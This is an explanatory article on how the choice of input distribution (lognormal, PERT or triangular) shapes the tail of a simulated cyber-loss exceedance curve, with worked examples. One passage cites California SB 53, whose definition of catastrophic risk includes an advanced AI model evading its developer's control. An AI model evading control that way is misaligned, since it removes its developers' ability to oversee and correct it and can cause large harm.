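# How the choice of input distributions shapes the tail of a simulated loss curve

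## From an expert's range to a loss exceedance curve

A loss exceedance curve plots, for each amount of money on the horizontal axis, the probability that losses over a stated period, usually a year, will exceed that amount. The curve starts at the probability of losing anything and falls to the right, since every loss above $10 million is also a loss above $5 million. Actuaries, portfolio managers and nuclear engineers use such curves under various names. *Risk Analysis Results*, part of the US Army Corps of Engineers' software documentation, lists "F-N curve", "survival function" and "Farmer's diagram", and recommends logarithmic scales because the amounts and probabilities can span several orders of magnitude.

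When losses are too rare for an analyst to draw the curve from records, the analyst usually relies on an expert's judgment and a simulation. The expert estimates how likely an incident is and gives a range for what it would cost. A computer then uses these estimates to simulate losses over thousands of hypothetical years.

### Why analysts left the coloured matrix

In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues trace the underlying formula to Robert Courtney, who in 1977 described the risk to a data-processing system as the impact of a mishap and the probability of encountering it. Two books from the 2010s turned the formula into a procedure that individual firms could follow. Freund and Jones (2014) set out Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which splits risk into how often losses occur and how large they are, then splits each of those further. Hubbard and Seiersen (2016),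 in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk*, offered a simpler version that runs in a spreadsheet.

An industry standard, The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, now supports FAIR. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls FAIR the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk in an actuarial style. Official guidance has also moved toward quantification. The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* praises drafts from NIST, the US standards agency, for naming simulation and three-point estimates among their techniques.

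Both books set out to replace the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, its cells coloured from green to red. Firms still rely heavily on such charts, Reynolds and colleagues write, because they have so little data. Hubbard and Seiersen keep the expert but replace the scales. Instead of rating likelihood as "2", the expert gives the event a 10% chance of happening in the next 12 months. A "medium" impact becomes a 90% chance that the loss lies between $1 million and $8 million, and the coloured cell becomes a loss exceedance curve. Much of their case is that dollars can be added up, whereas nobody can work out whether seven lows and two mediums are worse than one high. They also reject the complaint that firms lack the data for probabilities. The matrix, they answer, depends on the same expert and the same data, so a firm without enough data for probabilities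 doesn't have enough for a matrix either.

The statistician Jonathan Rougier is less critical of the matrix. In *Notes on Risk Assessment, I* (2016), he finds it useful for comparing risks, provided people define both axes and the period. They seldom do, and he calls the colours "fanciful".

The case for using numbers is good, but a simulation cannot run until somebody has specified how losses of different sizes are distributed. An expert can fill in a coloured cell without any view on that distribution.

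### The terms

Frequency is how often incidents happen, and severity is the size of the loss when one does. For each quantity the analyst does not know, the simulation draws values from a probability distribution, called the input distribution. A distribution can be drawn as a density curve, where the area under the curve between two amounts is the probability that the loss falls between them.

A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so a loss has a 95% chance of being below its 95th percentile. The median is the 50th percentile. The mean is the average of all possible losses, weighted by probability, and a few huge losses can pull it far above the median. For example, five losses of $1 million, $5 million, $10 million, $20 million and $964 million have a median of $10 million and a mean of $200 million.

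The tail is the part of a distribution beyond a high percentile, usually the 95th, and tails differ in how fast they thin out. With an exponential tail, each additional $100 million cuts the chance of a larger loss by the same factor. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls off more slowly than any exponential. It is fat-tailed if its tail falls off like a power of the loss, so that each doubling of the amount cuts the chance by the same factor and very large losses account for much of the risk. Every fat-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed, but the lognormal, the skewed shape that Hubbard and Seiersen use most, is heavy-tailed and not fat-tailed. Practitioners use these terms more loosely. The Open Group, for instance, recommends a lognormal for losses that may have a "fat tail".

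### An expert's range

Suppose an expert puts the chance of an incident in the coming year at 10% and rules out a second one. If the incident happens, the expert is 90% sure that the loss will be between $1 million and $100 million. Analysts usually read this 90% range as leaving 5% on each side, so $1 million is the 5th percentile of severity and $100 million is the 95th. Under The Open Group's standard, the analyst should expect the outcome to fall below the range no more than one time in 20, and above it no more than one time in 20.

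Experts need some training to give ranges that reflect how uncertain they are. Analytics' *Reducing cybersecurity risk* (2016), a magazine article on Hubbard and Seiersen's book, lists overconfident experts among the reasons firms understate risk. In one exercise, which The Open Group takes from Hubbard, the expert chooses between winning $1,000 if the true value falls inside the range and winning $1,000 if a wheel that is 90% black stops on black. An expert who prefers the wheel is less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it. The range is about right when the expert finds the two bets equally good.

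Losses can exceed the top of an expert's range. The Open Group calls the two ends "minimum" and "maximum" but allows a 5% chance of a value beyond each. Boise State University's *Module 5*, a chapter of a 2024 course text, uses the same words but tells students that the simulation will never produce a value outside them. If the expert has the first meaning in mind and the analyst's software applies the second, the simulation will leave out the top 5% of losses without either person noticing.

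The key loss threshold in this example is $1 billion, ten times the top of the range. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, uses the same figure. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control.

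The statute covers damage to anyone's property in one incident, while a firm's curve normally shows the firm's own losses over a year. The difference in period disappears if there is at most one incident a year, but the difference in what counts as a loss remains. A firm's legal bills belong on its own curve, for example, but are hardly damage to property. The billion dollars is therefore only a marker on the axis here, rather than a legal test.

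### The simulation loop

Monte Carlo simulation means drawing random values for every input many times and recording the loss each time. For the example, one run goes like this:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below 0.10, an incident happens this year; otherwise the year's loss is zero.
2. If an incident happens, draw its severity. The program picks a second random number between 0 and 1, treats it as a percentile, and looks up the loss at that percentile of the input distribution. A draw of 0.05 gives $1 million and a draw of 0.95 gives $100 million.
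3. Add up all the losses in that year.
4. Repeat for, say, 10,000 years.
5. Sort the years by total loss. For each amount on the horizontal axis, plot the share of years with a larger total.

The third step changes nothing when there is only one possible incident, but most real models have dozens, and their losses have to be added within each simulated year. Hubbard and Seiersen warn that simulating each risk separately and then adding the finished tallies gives a wrong answer unless the risks are perfectly correlated.

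If several incidents of one kind can strike in a year, the first step has to draw a number of incidents instead of a yes or no. A common choice is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady average rate. A Poisson rate that gives a 10% chance of at least one incident gives only about a 0.5% chance of two or more, so drawing a yes or no makes little difference in this case. For rare events, Rougier gives a rule that needs no simulation. The yearly chance of losing more than some amount is roughly the chance of an incident times the chance that a single incident costs more than that amount. Rougier applies this rule where the chance of a second event is below one in 20, and it is exact if a second incident is impossible.

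Of 10,000 simulated years, then, about 1,000 will contain an incident. About 50 of those incidents will cost less than $1 million, about 900 will fall inside the expert's range, and about 50 will cost more than $100 million. The expert's three numbers settle the following points on the curve, and only these:

| Loss larger than | Chance, given an incident | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | 10% |
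| $1 million | 95% | 9.5% |
| $100 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | between 0 and 5% | between 0 and 0.5% |

### What two percentiles leave open

In the second step of the loop, when the program draws 0.99, it must look up the 99th percentile of severity. The expert never gave that percentile, so the program takes it from the input distribution the analyst chose.

Two analysts could agree about every loss up to $100 million, the top of the expert's range, and differ only above it. One spreads the top 5% of probability evenly between $100 million and $200 million, which rules out a billion-dollar loss. The other puts the whole 5% at $5 billion, so one incident in 20 exceeds $1 billion. Both distributions match the expert's range exactly, but the top 5% adds $7.5 million to the mean loss per incident in the first and $250 million in the second. Losses inside the range, which holds 90% of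 the probability, can add at most $90 million.

Ruling out implausible gaps, such as a lump of probability at $5 billion with nothing between it and $100 million, does little to limit the tail. Even if the density must never rise as losses grow, an analyst can spread the top 5% evenly from $100 million to $1 trillion, which makes the chance of exceeding $1 billion, given an incident, 4.995%. Asking the expert for a most likely value, as The Open Group's method does, fixes where the density peaks but doesn't limit how far the tail reaches. Calibration training doesn't limit the tail either, because it checks how often the true value falls outside the expert's ranges but not how far outside.

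The choice of shape can matter even when there are data. Reynolds and colleagues collected loss figures from 25 large firms, encrypted so that only totals and counts were revealed. They modelled small incidents with a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on $50,000, and large ones with another centred on $450,000 with a standard deviation of $300,000. In 10,000 draws, 12% of incidents cost more than $500,000 and 1% more than $1 million. Under the same bell curves, the chance that an incident costs more than $2 million is about one in 30 million. The 25 firms could not have had enough incidents to support so small a figure. It comes from the bell curve, whose tail thins out extremely fast. Yet the researchers' own data form had a separate band for losses above $5 million.

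The standards do not prescribe a distribution. The Open Group calls its model "agnostic" about which distribution is right and leaves the choice to the analyst's knowledge of the risk. This is reasonable, since the right shape depends on the risk, but it means that two analysts can interview the same expert, follow the same standard and produce different curves.

Whether the difference matters depends on the decision. Hubbard and Seiersen have managers draw a risk tolerance curve, which shows the largest chance they will accept of exceeding each loss. The simulated curve should stay below it. For moderate losses, the expert's own numbers may be enough to decide. In the example, the simulated chance of losing more than $100 million in a year is 0.5%, so a board that accepts a 1% chance can approve the risk whatever the shape of the tail. But if the board also sets a limit of 0.1% on the yearly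 chance of losing more than $1 billion, the risk passes only if fewer than 1% of incidents cost that much, and the expert's range is compatible with any share from 0 to 5%.

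## Lognormal inputs

Analysts most often fill in the missing tail by assuming severity is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution. A lognormal is a symmetrical bell on an axis where each step multiplies the loss by ten, but on an ordinary dollar axis it bunches up near zero and has a long right tail.

A lognormal fitted to the expert's range of $1 million to $100 million gives a 0.05% chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion. The board would reject the risk only if that chance reached 1%, so the choice of a lognormal is enough to determine its decision.

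### Why analysts choose it

A loss can't be negative, but a normal distribution allows negative values. If an analyst fits one to the expert's range in dollars, it is centred on $50.5 million and nearly 5% of simulated incidents produce a gain. Its upper tail is also thin, with only one incident in 1,000 costing more than about $143 million. The lognormal avoids both problems. *Appendix X* of the US Government Accountability Office's guide to cost estimating describes it as having a known lower bound, no upper bound and a skew toward higher costs. *Bayesian Cybersecurity Loss Forecasting*, a practitioner's model from 2026, uses a lognormal for the same reasons.

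There is also a theoretical argument for the lognormal. If the cost of a data breach is the product of many independent factors, such as the number of customers affected, the share who sue and the average settlement, then its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms. A sum of many independent quantities tends toward a normal distribution, so the cost tends toward a lognormal. Wolfram traces this observation to Francis Galton in the 1870s.

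The argument is weaker for real incidents because an incident may have only three or four such factors, and some costs, such as legal bills and lost sales, add instead of multiplying. The theorem also describes the middle of a distribution much better than its tail. For example, a loss could start at $10 million and have ten independent factors that each multiply or divide it by 1.557 with equal probability. The result would be between $1 million and $100 million 89% of the time, almost exactly as the expert said. But the largest possible loss, when all ten factors multiply, would be about $837 million, so a lognormal that matches the middle of this distribution would include billion-dollar losses that cannot happen. If one of the factors had a fat tail, the lognormal would instead understate the probability of extreme losses.

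Modelers probably choose lognormals for convenience at least as much as for theoretical reasons. In Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, typing two numbers with "to" between them creates a lognormal with those numbers as the ends of its 90% range. The documentation's stated reason is that lognormals are "commonly used in practice".

### From two numbers to a curve

In any normal distribution, 5% of the probability lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and another 5% lies more than 1.645 below it. A 90% range is therefore 3.29 standard deviations wide. Buckbee, in *Practical Cyber Threat Cost Analysis*, sets out the recipe that follows from this and credits it to Hubbard. Call the lower bound L and the upper bound U, and take natural logarithms (ln):

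- mu = (ln L + ln U) / 2
- sigma = (ln U − ln L) / 3.29

Mu and sigma are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. The median loss is e to the power mu, which always equals the square root of L times U.

In the example, ln L is 13.82 and ln U is 18.42, so mu is 16.12 and sigma is 1.40. The median is $10 million. To find any other percentile, the analyst multiplies the median by e^(z × sigma), where z is the number of standard deviations that percentile lies above the mean of a normal distribution. The 99th percentile has a z of 2.33, which gives $260 million. The mean loss is the median times e^(sigma²/2), or $26.6 million.

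| Point on the curve | Loss, given an incident |
|---|---|
| Most likely value (peak of the density) | $1.4 million |
| Median | $10 million |
| Mean | $26.6 million |
| 95th percentile | $100 million |
| 99th percentile | $260 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $756 million |

The top of the range is ten times the median, and one billion dollars is 100 times the median. On a logarithmic scale, one billion is therefore twice as far from the median as the top of the range is, at 3.29 standard deviations. An incident has a 0.05% chance, or 1 in 2,000, of exceeding it. Since the chance of an incident is 10% a year, a loss above one billion dollars occurs in one year in 20,000.

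About three-quarters of incidents cost less than the mean. The one in 20 that cost more than $100 million contribute 40% of it.

The divisor 3.29 is right only for a 90% range. An 80% range needs 2.56 and a 95% range needs 3.92, and using the wrong divisor has a large effect on the tail. Google's *lognormal_dist_from_range*, a function in a marketing-analysis library, converts a range to a lognormal in the same way but defaults to a 95% range. An analyst who entered the expert's 90% range without changing the default would get a sigma of 1.17, and the chance of a billion-dollar loss would fall from one in 2,000 to about one in 23,000. In *How To Do Rapid Risk Interviews*, Seiersen (2023) asks experts for 80% ranges. If $1 million to $100 million were an 80% range, the chance of a billion-dollar loss would be about one in 190.

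The two bounds also fix the lognormal's median, so it may not match the expert's. If the expert thinks the loss is as likely to be above $30 million as below it, for example, no lognormal can match all three figures. Tony Martin-Vegue, whose 2026 book is recommended in *The Moon Exploded*, asks experts for the 50th percentile as well as the 5th and 95th, so the analyst can check the curve against the expert's median. *Risk Quantification Prototype*, code for a 2024 conference talk, reports how far the expert's median is from the lognormal's, but its simulation still draws from the curve set by the two bounds.

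The prototype labels that middle figure "most likely", but the check needs the median. The most likely value of a lognormal is its peak, which in the example is $1.4 million, about a seventh of the median. An expert who answers the question literally will give a number that is much too low.

### The ratio of the bounds

Sigma depends only on the ratio of the two bounds, R = U / L, which also determines how far the tail extends past the upper bound. The upper bound is 1.645 sigmas above the median on the logarithmic scale, and the 99.9th percentile is 3.09 sigmas above it. The gap is 1.445 sigmas, or 0.44 × ln R, so the 99.9th percentile is about R to the power 0.44 times the upper bound. That is 2.8 times the upper bound when R is 10, 7.6 times when R is 100 and 21 times when R is 1,000.

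One consequence is easy to miss. Suppose the expert is firm about the top of the range, $100 million, and changes only the bottom:

| Lower bound | R | Sigma | Median | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Chance of more than $1 billion, given an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 0.70 | $32 million | $40 million | $275 million | 0.00004% |
| $1 million | 100 | 1.40 | $10 million | $26.6 million | $756 million | 0.05% |
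| $100,000 | 1,000 | 2.10 | $3.2 million | $29 million | $2.1 billion | 0.31% |
| $10,000 | 10,000 | 2.80 | $1 million | $50 million | $5.7 billion | 0.68% |
| $2,000 | 50,000 | 3.29 | $450,000 | $100 million | $11.6 billion | 0.95% |

A lognormal is symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so stretching its lower side stretches its upper side too. If an expert decides that the mildest incidents might cost $100,000 instead of $1 million, the chance of a billion-dollar loss rises sixfold, even though the change is, if anything, reassuring. The model links the cost of small incidents to the chance of catastrophic ones, though the two need not be related.

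On the log scale, the mean of a lognormal is sigma/2 standard deviations above the median, so it moves to higher percentiles as sigma grows. When sigma exceeds 3.29, which corresponds to an R of about 50,000, the mean is above the 95th percentile, so more than 95% of incidents cost less than the mean. The last row is close to this threshold.

Narrow ranges produce thin tails. In Buckbee's worked example, an online retailer's staff put the cost of a ransomware attack between $500,000 and $1 million. R is 2 and sigma is 0.21, so the 99.9th percentile is about $1.4 million. The simulation will almost never produce a $2 million attack, even over many simulated years. The staff were thinking mainly about lost sales during an outage of a day or two. The range may be sensible for those losses, but it doesn't account for a lawsuit or a ruined customer database.

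### Mistaking the midpoint for the mean

The midpoint of the expert's range, $50.5 million, is nearly twice the lognormal's mean of $26.6 million. The midpoint would equal the average loss if the distribution were symmetrical, so it is easy to mistake one for the other.

The mistake does more harm when it gets into the simulation. Oracle's *Lognormal Distribution*, a help page for its Crystal Ball software, says the program's default inputs are the arithmetic mean and standard deviation of the loss itself, not of its logarithm. An analyst who applies the recipe but forgets to take logarithms will enter a mean of $50.5 million and a standard deviation of $30.1 million. The program will build a valid lognormal from these numbers, but its 90% range will run from about $17.5 million to $107 million. The 99.9th percentile falls from $756 million to about $238 million, and the chance of a billion-dollar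 loss to less than one in 100 million. The model may even seem conservative, because its average loss is too high.

Analysts with loss records can make the same error. Oracle's *Lognormal Example* warns them to take the logarithm of each figure before calculating the mean and standard deviation, because the raw data "will not give you the correct lognormal distribution".

Seiersen offers a shortcut for estimating the mean of a skewed range by hand, which is to add 30% of the 10th percentile, 40% of the median and 30% of the 90th percentile. In the running example those percentiles are $1.7 million, $10 million and $60 million, so the shortcut gives $22.5 million, which is about 15% too low but far better than the midpoint. Seiersen presents it as a shorthand, to be followed by fuller analysis. The shortcut gets worse as sigma rises because it doesn't reflect how far losses extend beyond the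 90th percentile.

### A lognormal from loss records

Recorded cyber losses span a much wider range than the expert's. The *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022), from the research firm Cyentia Institute, covers 1,893 publicly reported losses from 2012 to 2021, ranging from $32 to $12 billion. The institute tested several distributions and found that a lognormal fitted best. *Risk Quantification Prototype* gives its parameters as a mu of 12.56 and a sigma of 3.07.

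With these two numbers, the median loss is about $0.28 million and the mean is about $32 million, more than 100 times as much. The 90% range runs from roughly $1,800 to $44 million, so R is about 24,000. About 94% of incidents cost less than the mean, and the costliest 5% contribute 92% of the mean. Seiersen's shortcut gives a mean of $4.5 million, a seventh of the correct value.

The fitted curve is reasonably close to the records it was fitted to, which have a median of $259,000, a 95th percentile of $52 million and a mean of more than $25 million. Even the $12 billion loss is not very surprising, because with these parameters a sample of 1,893 incidents has roughly a 40% chance of containing at least one loss that large.

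An analyst shouldn't simply copy a sigma of 3.07 into one firm's model, because the records mix tiny businesses with multinationals and lost laptops with ransomware, whereas the expert in the example describes one kind of incident at one firm. But firm size explains less of the spread than one might expect. The Cyentia Institute also reports typical and 95th-percentile losses by revenue band, from firms earning under $100,000 a year to those earning over $100 billion. If losses within each band are lognormal, those figures imply sigmas between about 2.0 and 3.1. The expert's sigma of 1.4 implies a narrower range than any of these, and experts' ranges do tend to be too narrow.

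### How far to trust the tail

The lognormal has several advantages as a default. It needs only the two numbers that experts are trained to give, never produces a negative loss, and allows losses well beyond the top of the range. It also fits the 2022 cyber records over most of their span. The Cyentia Institute found that it fitted much better than a version of PERT, a distribution with a fixed maximum.

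The data stop supporting the lognormal at around $1 billion, where the fitted curve begins to predict fewer losses than the records contain. The institute says it is not surprising that the fit becomes unreliable at the edge of the data. That is fair, but a board that wants to know about billion-dollar losses needs reliable estimates in that range.

Small losses can distort the tail of a fitted lognormal. In the Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which covers losses from 2015 to 2024, the distribution is no longer a clean bell on the logarithmic scale because it has a bump on its lower side. The bump consists largely of low-cost accidental data disclosures. The institute suggests that new rules may have forced firms to disclose minor incidents they once kept quiet. An analyst who fits a single lognormal to all these losses will get a larger sigma because of the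 bump, and a larger sigma can raise the estimated chance of a billion-dollar loss even if only the reporting of minor incidents has changed.

A lognormal that fits the body perfectly is still an extrapolation above the 95th percentile, because other shapes fit the body about as well. Buckbee notes that curve-fitting software often can't distinguish a lognormal from a power law. *Loss Models*, an actuarial textbook by Klugman, Panjer and Willmot (2012), includes another alternative, the log-t distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a t distribution. The t distribution resembles the normal but has heavier tails, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom controls how heavy they are.

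A log-t with five degrees of freedom can match the expert's range exactly and have the same $10 million median. Its 75th percentile is $23 million, compared with $26 million for the lognormal. No expert could choose between the two from ordinary incidents. But the log-t's 99.9th percentile is $8.4 billion instead of $756 million, and its mean is infinite. It gives a 0.5% chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion, ten times the lognormal's figure. The risk would still pass the board's test, with a yearly chance of 0.05% against a limit of 0.1%. Under the lognormal, the yearly chance is one-twentieth of the limit, but most of that apparent safety margin comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

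## Triangular and PERT inputs

Many risk tools use the triangular or PERT distribution instead of a lognormal. The analyst asks the expert for a minimum, a most likely value (the mode) and a maximum. The simulation never draws a loss outside that range, whereas a lognormal has no upper limit.

Suppose the expert in the running example adds that the most likely loss is $10 million. A common shortcut is to enter $1 million, $10 million and $100 million as the minimum, most likely and maximum values. The simulated chance of a loss above $100 million, which the expert had put at 5%, is then zero under either distribution, and so is the chance of a billion-dollar loss.

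### Two shapes from three numbers

The triangular density rises in a straight line from the minimum to the mode, then falls in a straight line to the maximum. Its mean is the plain average of the three values. For any loss x between the mode and the maximum:

- chance of exceeding x = (max − x)² / ((max − min) × (max − mode))

In the example, with amounts in millions of dollars, the denominator is 99 × 90 = 8,910, so the chance of exceeding $91 million is 9²/8,910, or about 0.9%.

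PERT is a smooth curve over the same interval. It is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between two limits, stretched to run from the minimum to the maximum. The density at x is proportional to (x − min)^(p − 1) × (max − x)^(q − 1), where

- p = 1 + 4 × (mode − min) / (max − min)
- q = 1 + 4 × (max − mode) / (max − min)

The two parameters, p and q, always add up to 6, and the mean is (min + 4 × mode + max)/6. In the example, p is 1.36, q is 4.64 and the mean is $23.5 million.

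The PERT tail has no formula as short as the triangular one, but spreadsheets can calculate it. Close to the maximum, the chance of a larger loss shrinks roughly as the remaining distance raised to the power q for the PERT, and as the square of that distance for the triangular. Halving the distance divides the triangular chance by four and the PERT chance by about 25, so a PERT simulation seldom comes near the expert's maximum.

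### From missile schedules to cyber risk

PERT began as a way to schedule the Polaris missile. The Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes a project that started that January, with staff from the Navy, Booz Allen & Hamilton and Lockheed. Engineers gave optimistic, likely and pessimistic times for each activity, which the team needed to turn into a mean and a variance.

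The PERT team assumed a beta distribution with its peak at the most likely time and a standard deviation of one-sixth of the range. It had no data on how activity times were distributed and wrote that it chose the beta by intuition. Finding the exact mean required solving a cubic equation for each activity, so the team used the approximation (min + 4 × mode + max)/6. For example, when the most likely time was 25% of the way along the range, the exact mean was 32.3% of the way along and the formula gave 33.3%. Modern software instead treats this formula as exact and derives the distribution's shape from it.

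The formula puzzled people from early on. Clark (1962) wrote a two-page note, *The PERT Model for the Distribution of an Activity Time*, because analysts kept asking where the claims about the distribution in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* had come from. Clark had co-written that paper in 1959.

The original PERT method defined the pessimistic time as one that an activity might need in about one case in a hundred, "barring acts of God". Those acts included the failure of a research project that every expert expected to succeed, so the Navy left out the kind of surprise that a loss model's tail is supposed to cover. The team also cared mainly about sums of many activity times, which are roughly normal whatever the shape of each part, so only the means and variances mattered. In a loss exceedance curve for a single rare incident, the shape matters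 too, because each simulated loss is drawn directly from the chosen distribution.

PERT reached cyber risk largely through FAIR. *Know your cyber blind spots* (Harner, Beck and Fleisher, 2020), a white paper from the actuarial firm Milliman, cites Freund and Jones's book for its claim that current industry applications rely on PERT. Derive's *pyfair*, an open-source FAIR tool, takes low, mode and high values for each uncertain factor. SaferAI, which models risks from AI, has also used PERT.

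Many tools add a fourth input, the weight on the mode (g), which replaces the 4 in the formulas for p and q. The mean of this modified PERT is (min + g × mode + max)/(g + 2). *pyfair* calls the weight gamma, and other tools present it as the analyst's confidence in the most likely value. Vose Software's *Probability distributions used in Tamara*, the documentation for a project-risk tool, recommends a weight of 3 on the grounds that the standard PERT gives the extreme tail too little probability.

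In the example, a weight of 2 gives a mean of $30 million and a 99.9th percentile of $92 million, while a weight of 10 gives $17 million and $58 million. An expert who becomes more confident about the typical loss therefore lowers the simulated extreme losses, even though that confidence is not evidence about the tail. No weight lets the simulation exceed $100 million. The Open Group has since dropped the confidence level from its standard, so the analyst has to express that confidence through the choice of distribution.

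### The 90% range as a pair of limits

The shortcut is easy to take because a word like "maximum" can mean either an absolute limit or the top of a 90% range. The FAIR Institute's *Calibrated Estimation for FAIR™ Cyber Risk Quantitative Analysis* works through an estimate of how often attackers will try to break into a customer database. The analyst starts with an absurdly wide range, from once in five years to 100 times a year, then reasons about the network and lowers what the article calls the "maximum" to 24 and then to 8. Finally, the analyst compares bets until 90% confident in the range and ends with half an attempt to six attempts a year, so the "maximum" is by then only the top of a 90% range.

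Hubbard and Seiersen describe the bounds of a triangular distribution as absolute limits, a 100% interval, but for a lognormal they ask for a 90% interval. An analyst who switches between the two in the same spreadsheet also has to change the question they ask the expert.

With the expert's range entered as limits, the three shapes compare as follows:

| Loss, given an incident | Lognormal | PERT | Triangular |
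|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $1 million | $3.8 million | $7.7 million |
| Median | $10 million | $20 million | $33 million |
| Mean | $26.6 million | $23.5 million | $37 million |
| 95th percentile | $100 million | $54 million | $79 million |
| 99th percentile | $260 million | $68 million | $91 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $756 million | $81 million | $97 million |
| Chance of more than $1 billion | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |

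The shortcut also narrows the 90% range. The PERT's 90% range runs from $3.8 million to $54 million, so its ends differ by a factor of 14 instead of 100. The expert put the yearly chance of losing more than $100 million at 0.5%, but the simulated chance is zero. A board that limits the yearly chance of such losses to 0.1% should reject this risk on the expert's numbers alone, but the simulation would lead it to approve.

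A reviewer who looks only at average losses will miss these differences in the tail. The PERT's mean is within 12% of the lognormal's. The triangular's mean is almost 40% higher than the lognormal's, which makes the model seem conservative even though its 99.9th percentile is about an eighth of the lognormal's. The higher mean comes from ordinary incidents, because the triangle's straight sides put a lot of probability between $20 million and $80 million.

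The worst simulated loss will also look reassuringly stable. One PERT incident in 1,000 costs more than $81 million, and one in 10,000 costs more than $88 million. For the lognormal, those thresholds are $756 million and $1.8 billion. Cardoso, in *PERT distribution leads to overconfidence in outcomes*, found a similar effect in simulated project schedules where a task could not start until several earlier tasks had all finished. Adding more earlier tasks made the forecast start date less certain with lognormal inputs but more certain with PERT inputs, because the slowest task was almost always near its limit. Cardoso's employer sells an alternative forecasting method, but the effect follows from having a limit.

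### Fitting the percentiles

A more careful analyst treats $1 million and $100 million as the 5th and 95th percentiles, keeps the mode at $10 million, and solves for the minimum and maximum. GoldSim's *BetaPERT Distribution* takes the two ends as the minimum and maximum by default. It has a checkbox for entering the 10th and 90th percentiles instead, but the analyst still can't enter the 5th and 95th directly.

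For the triangular distribution, the solution is a minimum of about −$11 million and a maximum of about $129 million. These inputs restore the 5% chance of exceeding $100 million, but 4% of incidents now produce a gain instead of a loss, and the 99.9th percentile is only $125 million. A standard PERT needs a minimum of about −$3.5 million and a maximum of about $198 million, and its 99.9th percentile is $156 million.

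An analyst could instead fix the minimum at zero and not match the expert's 5th percentile. The upper end of the triangular distribution then barely changes, with a maximum of about $127 million, but the 5th percentile is $8 million instead of the expert's $1 million.

Changing the mode would not remove the negative losses. A triangular distribution that starts at zero or above can match a 90% range only if the top is no more than about 31 times the bottom. The limit is about 44 times for a standard PERT and about 58 times for a modified PERT, even with the best choice of weight on the mode. The expert's ratio is 100, and the cyber losses that the Cyentia Institute collected had a ratio of about 24,000. On a dollar axis, these distributions therefore cannot match ranges that span several orders of magnitude without allowing negative losses.

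Drawing the triangle on a logarithmic axis eliminates the negative losses. Centred on $10 million and fitted to the expert's range, it runs from about $345,000 to $290 million. This describes the expert's beliefs much better than the shortcut does and requires no extra questions, but it still makes a billion-dollar loss impossible. The expert has said nothing to justify a limit of $290 million, any more than one of $129 million or $198 million.

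### When the loss is a product

Because FAIR models build a loss from smaller quantities, they can hide the limit. Say an analyst estimates the cost of a data breach from three independent inputs, each with a standard PERT:

- customers affected: 100,000 to 1 million, most likely 300,000
- share who claim: 1% to 10%, most likely 3%
- cost per claim: $1,000 to $10,000, most likely $3,000

The product of the three is a loss between $1 million and $1 billion. In the middle, it is hard to tell from a lognormal, as with the earlier loss built from ten factors. Its 90% range is about $12 million to $144 million, compared with $12.5 million to $149 million for a lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation on the logarithmic scale. An analyst who plots the simulated losses will see a skewed curve with a long right side, and may conclude that the model has a heavy tail.

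The two distributions diverge further into the tail. The 99.9th percentile is about $310 million for the product and $440 million for the lognormal. The lognormal has about a one in 70,000 chance of exceeding $1 billion, a level the product cannot exceed. For the product to exceed even $900 million, all three inputs must be above 90% of their own maxima, which almost never happens when the inputs are independent.

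The $1 billion maximum loss in this example is the product of three separate judgments, perhaps made by three different people. Nobody decided that it was the worst possible loss. Before showing the curve to a board, the analyst should multiply the maxima and ask whether anyone believes the result.

### Real limits and guessed ones

A maximum makes sense for some inputs. A firm can't lose more customer records than it holds, and Hubbard and Seiersen give the number of records lost as an example of an input that fits a triangular distribution. The share of customers who claim can't exceed 100%, but a lognormal distribution for that share would sometimes produce more claimants than customers.

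These shapes are also easy to explain. Vose Software's *Distributions used in modeling expert opinion*, part of the documentation for a spreadsheet add-in, says that an expert can picture all three values and see at once how changing one affects the distribution. Few experts could do this with sigma. The company's Tamara guide adds that a finite maximum prevents the impossibly long project delays that a lognormal occasionally produces. An analyst can also avoid absurd values by truncating a lognormal, but someone still has to supply the maximum.

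The maximum is hard to supply when the input is a loss. Vose Software concedes that many quantities have a maximum that is "almost unbounded and could be enormous". It considers the triangular distribution usually inappropriate for them, because the results depend heavily on whether the expert gives the largest conceivable value or a "practical" maximum. The company treats it as an advantage that PERT's mean is less sensitive to the maximum. This helps if the goal is a stable average, but it doesn't help with the tail, because the PERT distribution still stops at whatever maximum the expert gave.

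The company that built Tamara found that experts are often uncomfortable estimating the maximum impact of a rare event, or even imagining the scenario. Tamara therefore takes a 90th percentile as input and extrapolates to a finite maximum. A 90th percentile is easier to estimate, and asking for one avoids confusing a percentile with a limit, but it means the software sets the worst case instead of the expert. *Better Estimation of PERT Activity Time Parameters* also argues for asking experts for different inputs. It proposes formulas that still use three points but rely on probabilities people can assess more reliably than PERT's inputs.

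Entering a generous maximum does not solve the problem. If the analyst keeps the minimum and mode but raises the maximum to $1 billion, the PERT's mean jumps from $23.5 million to $173.5 million. The share of incidents costing more than $100 million rises to 61%, when the expert said 5%. With a triangular distribution, it would be 82%. Raising the maximum stretches the whole of either distribution, so the analyst cannot allow for a rare catastrophe without making ordinary incidents far too expensive. Harner and colleagues quote a practitioner's warning that PERT gives no useful results when the maximum is a very large multiple of the most likely value. They favour models that trace how one event leads to another, and object that analysts run simulations on PERT curves as if these were historical records.

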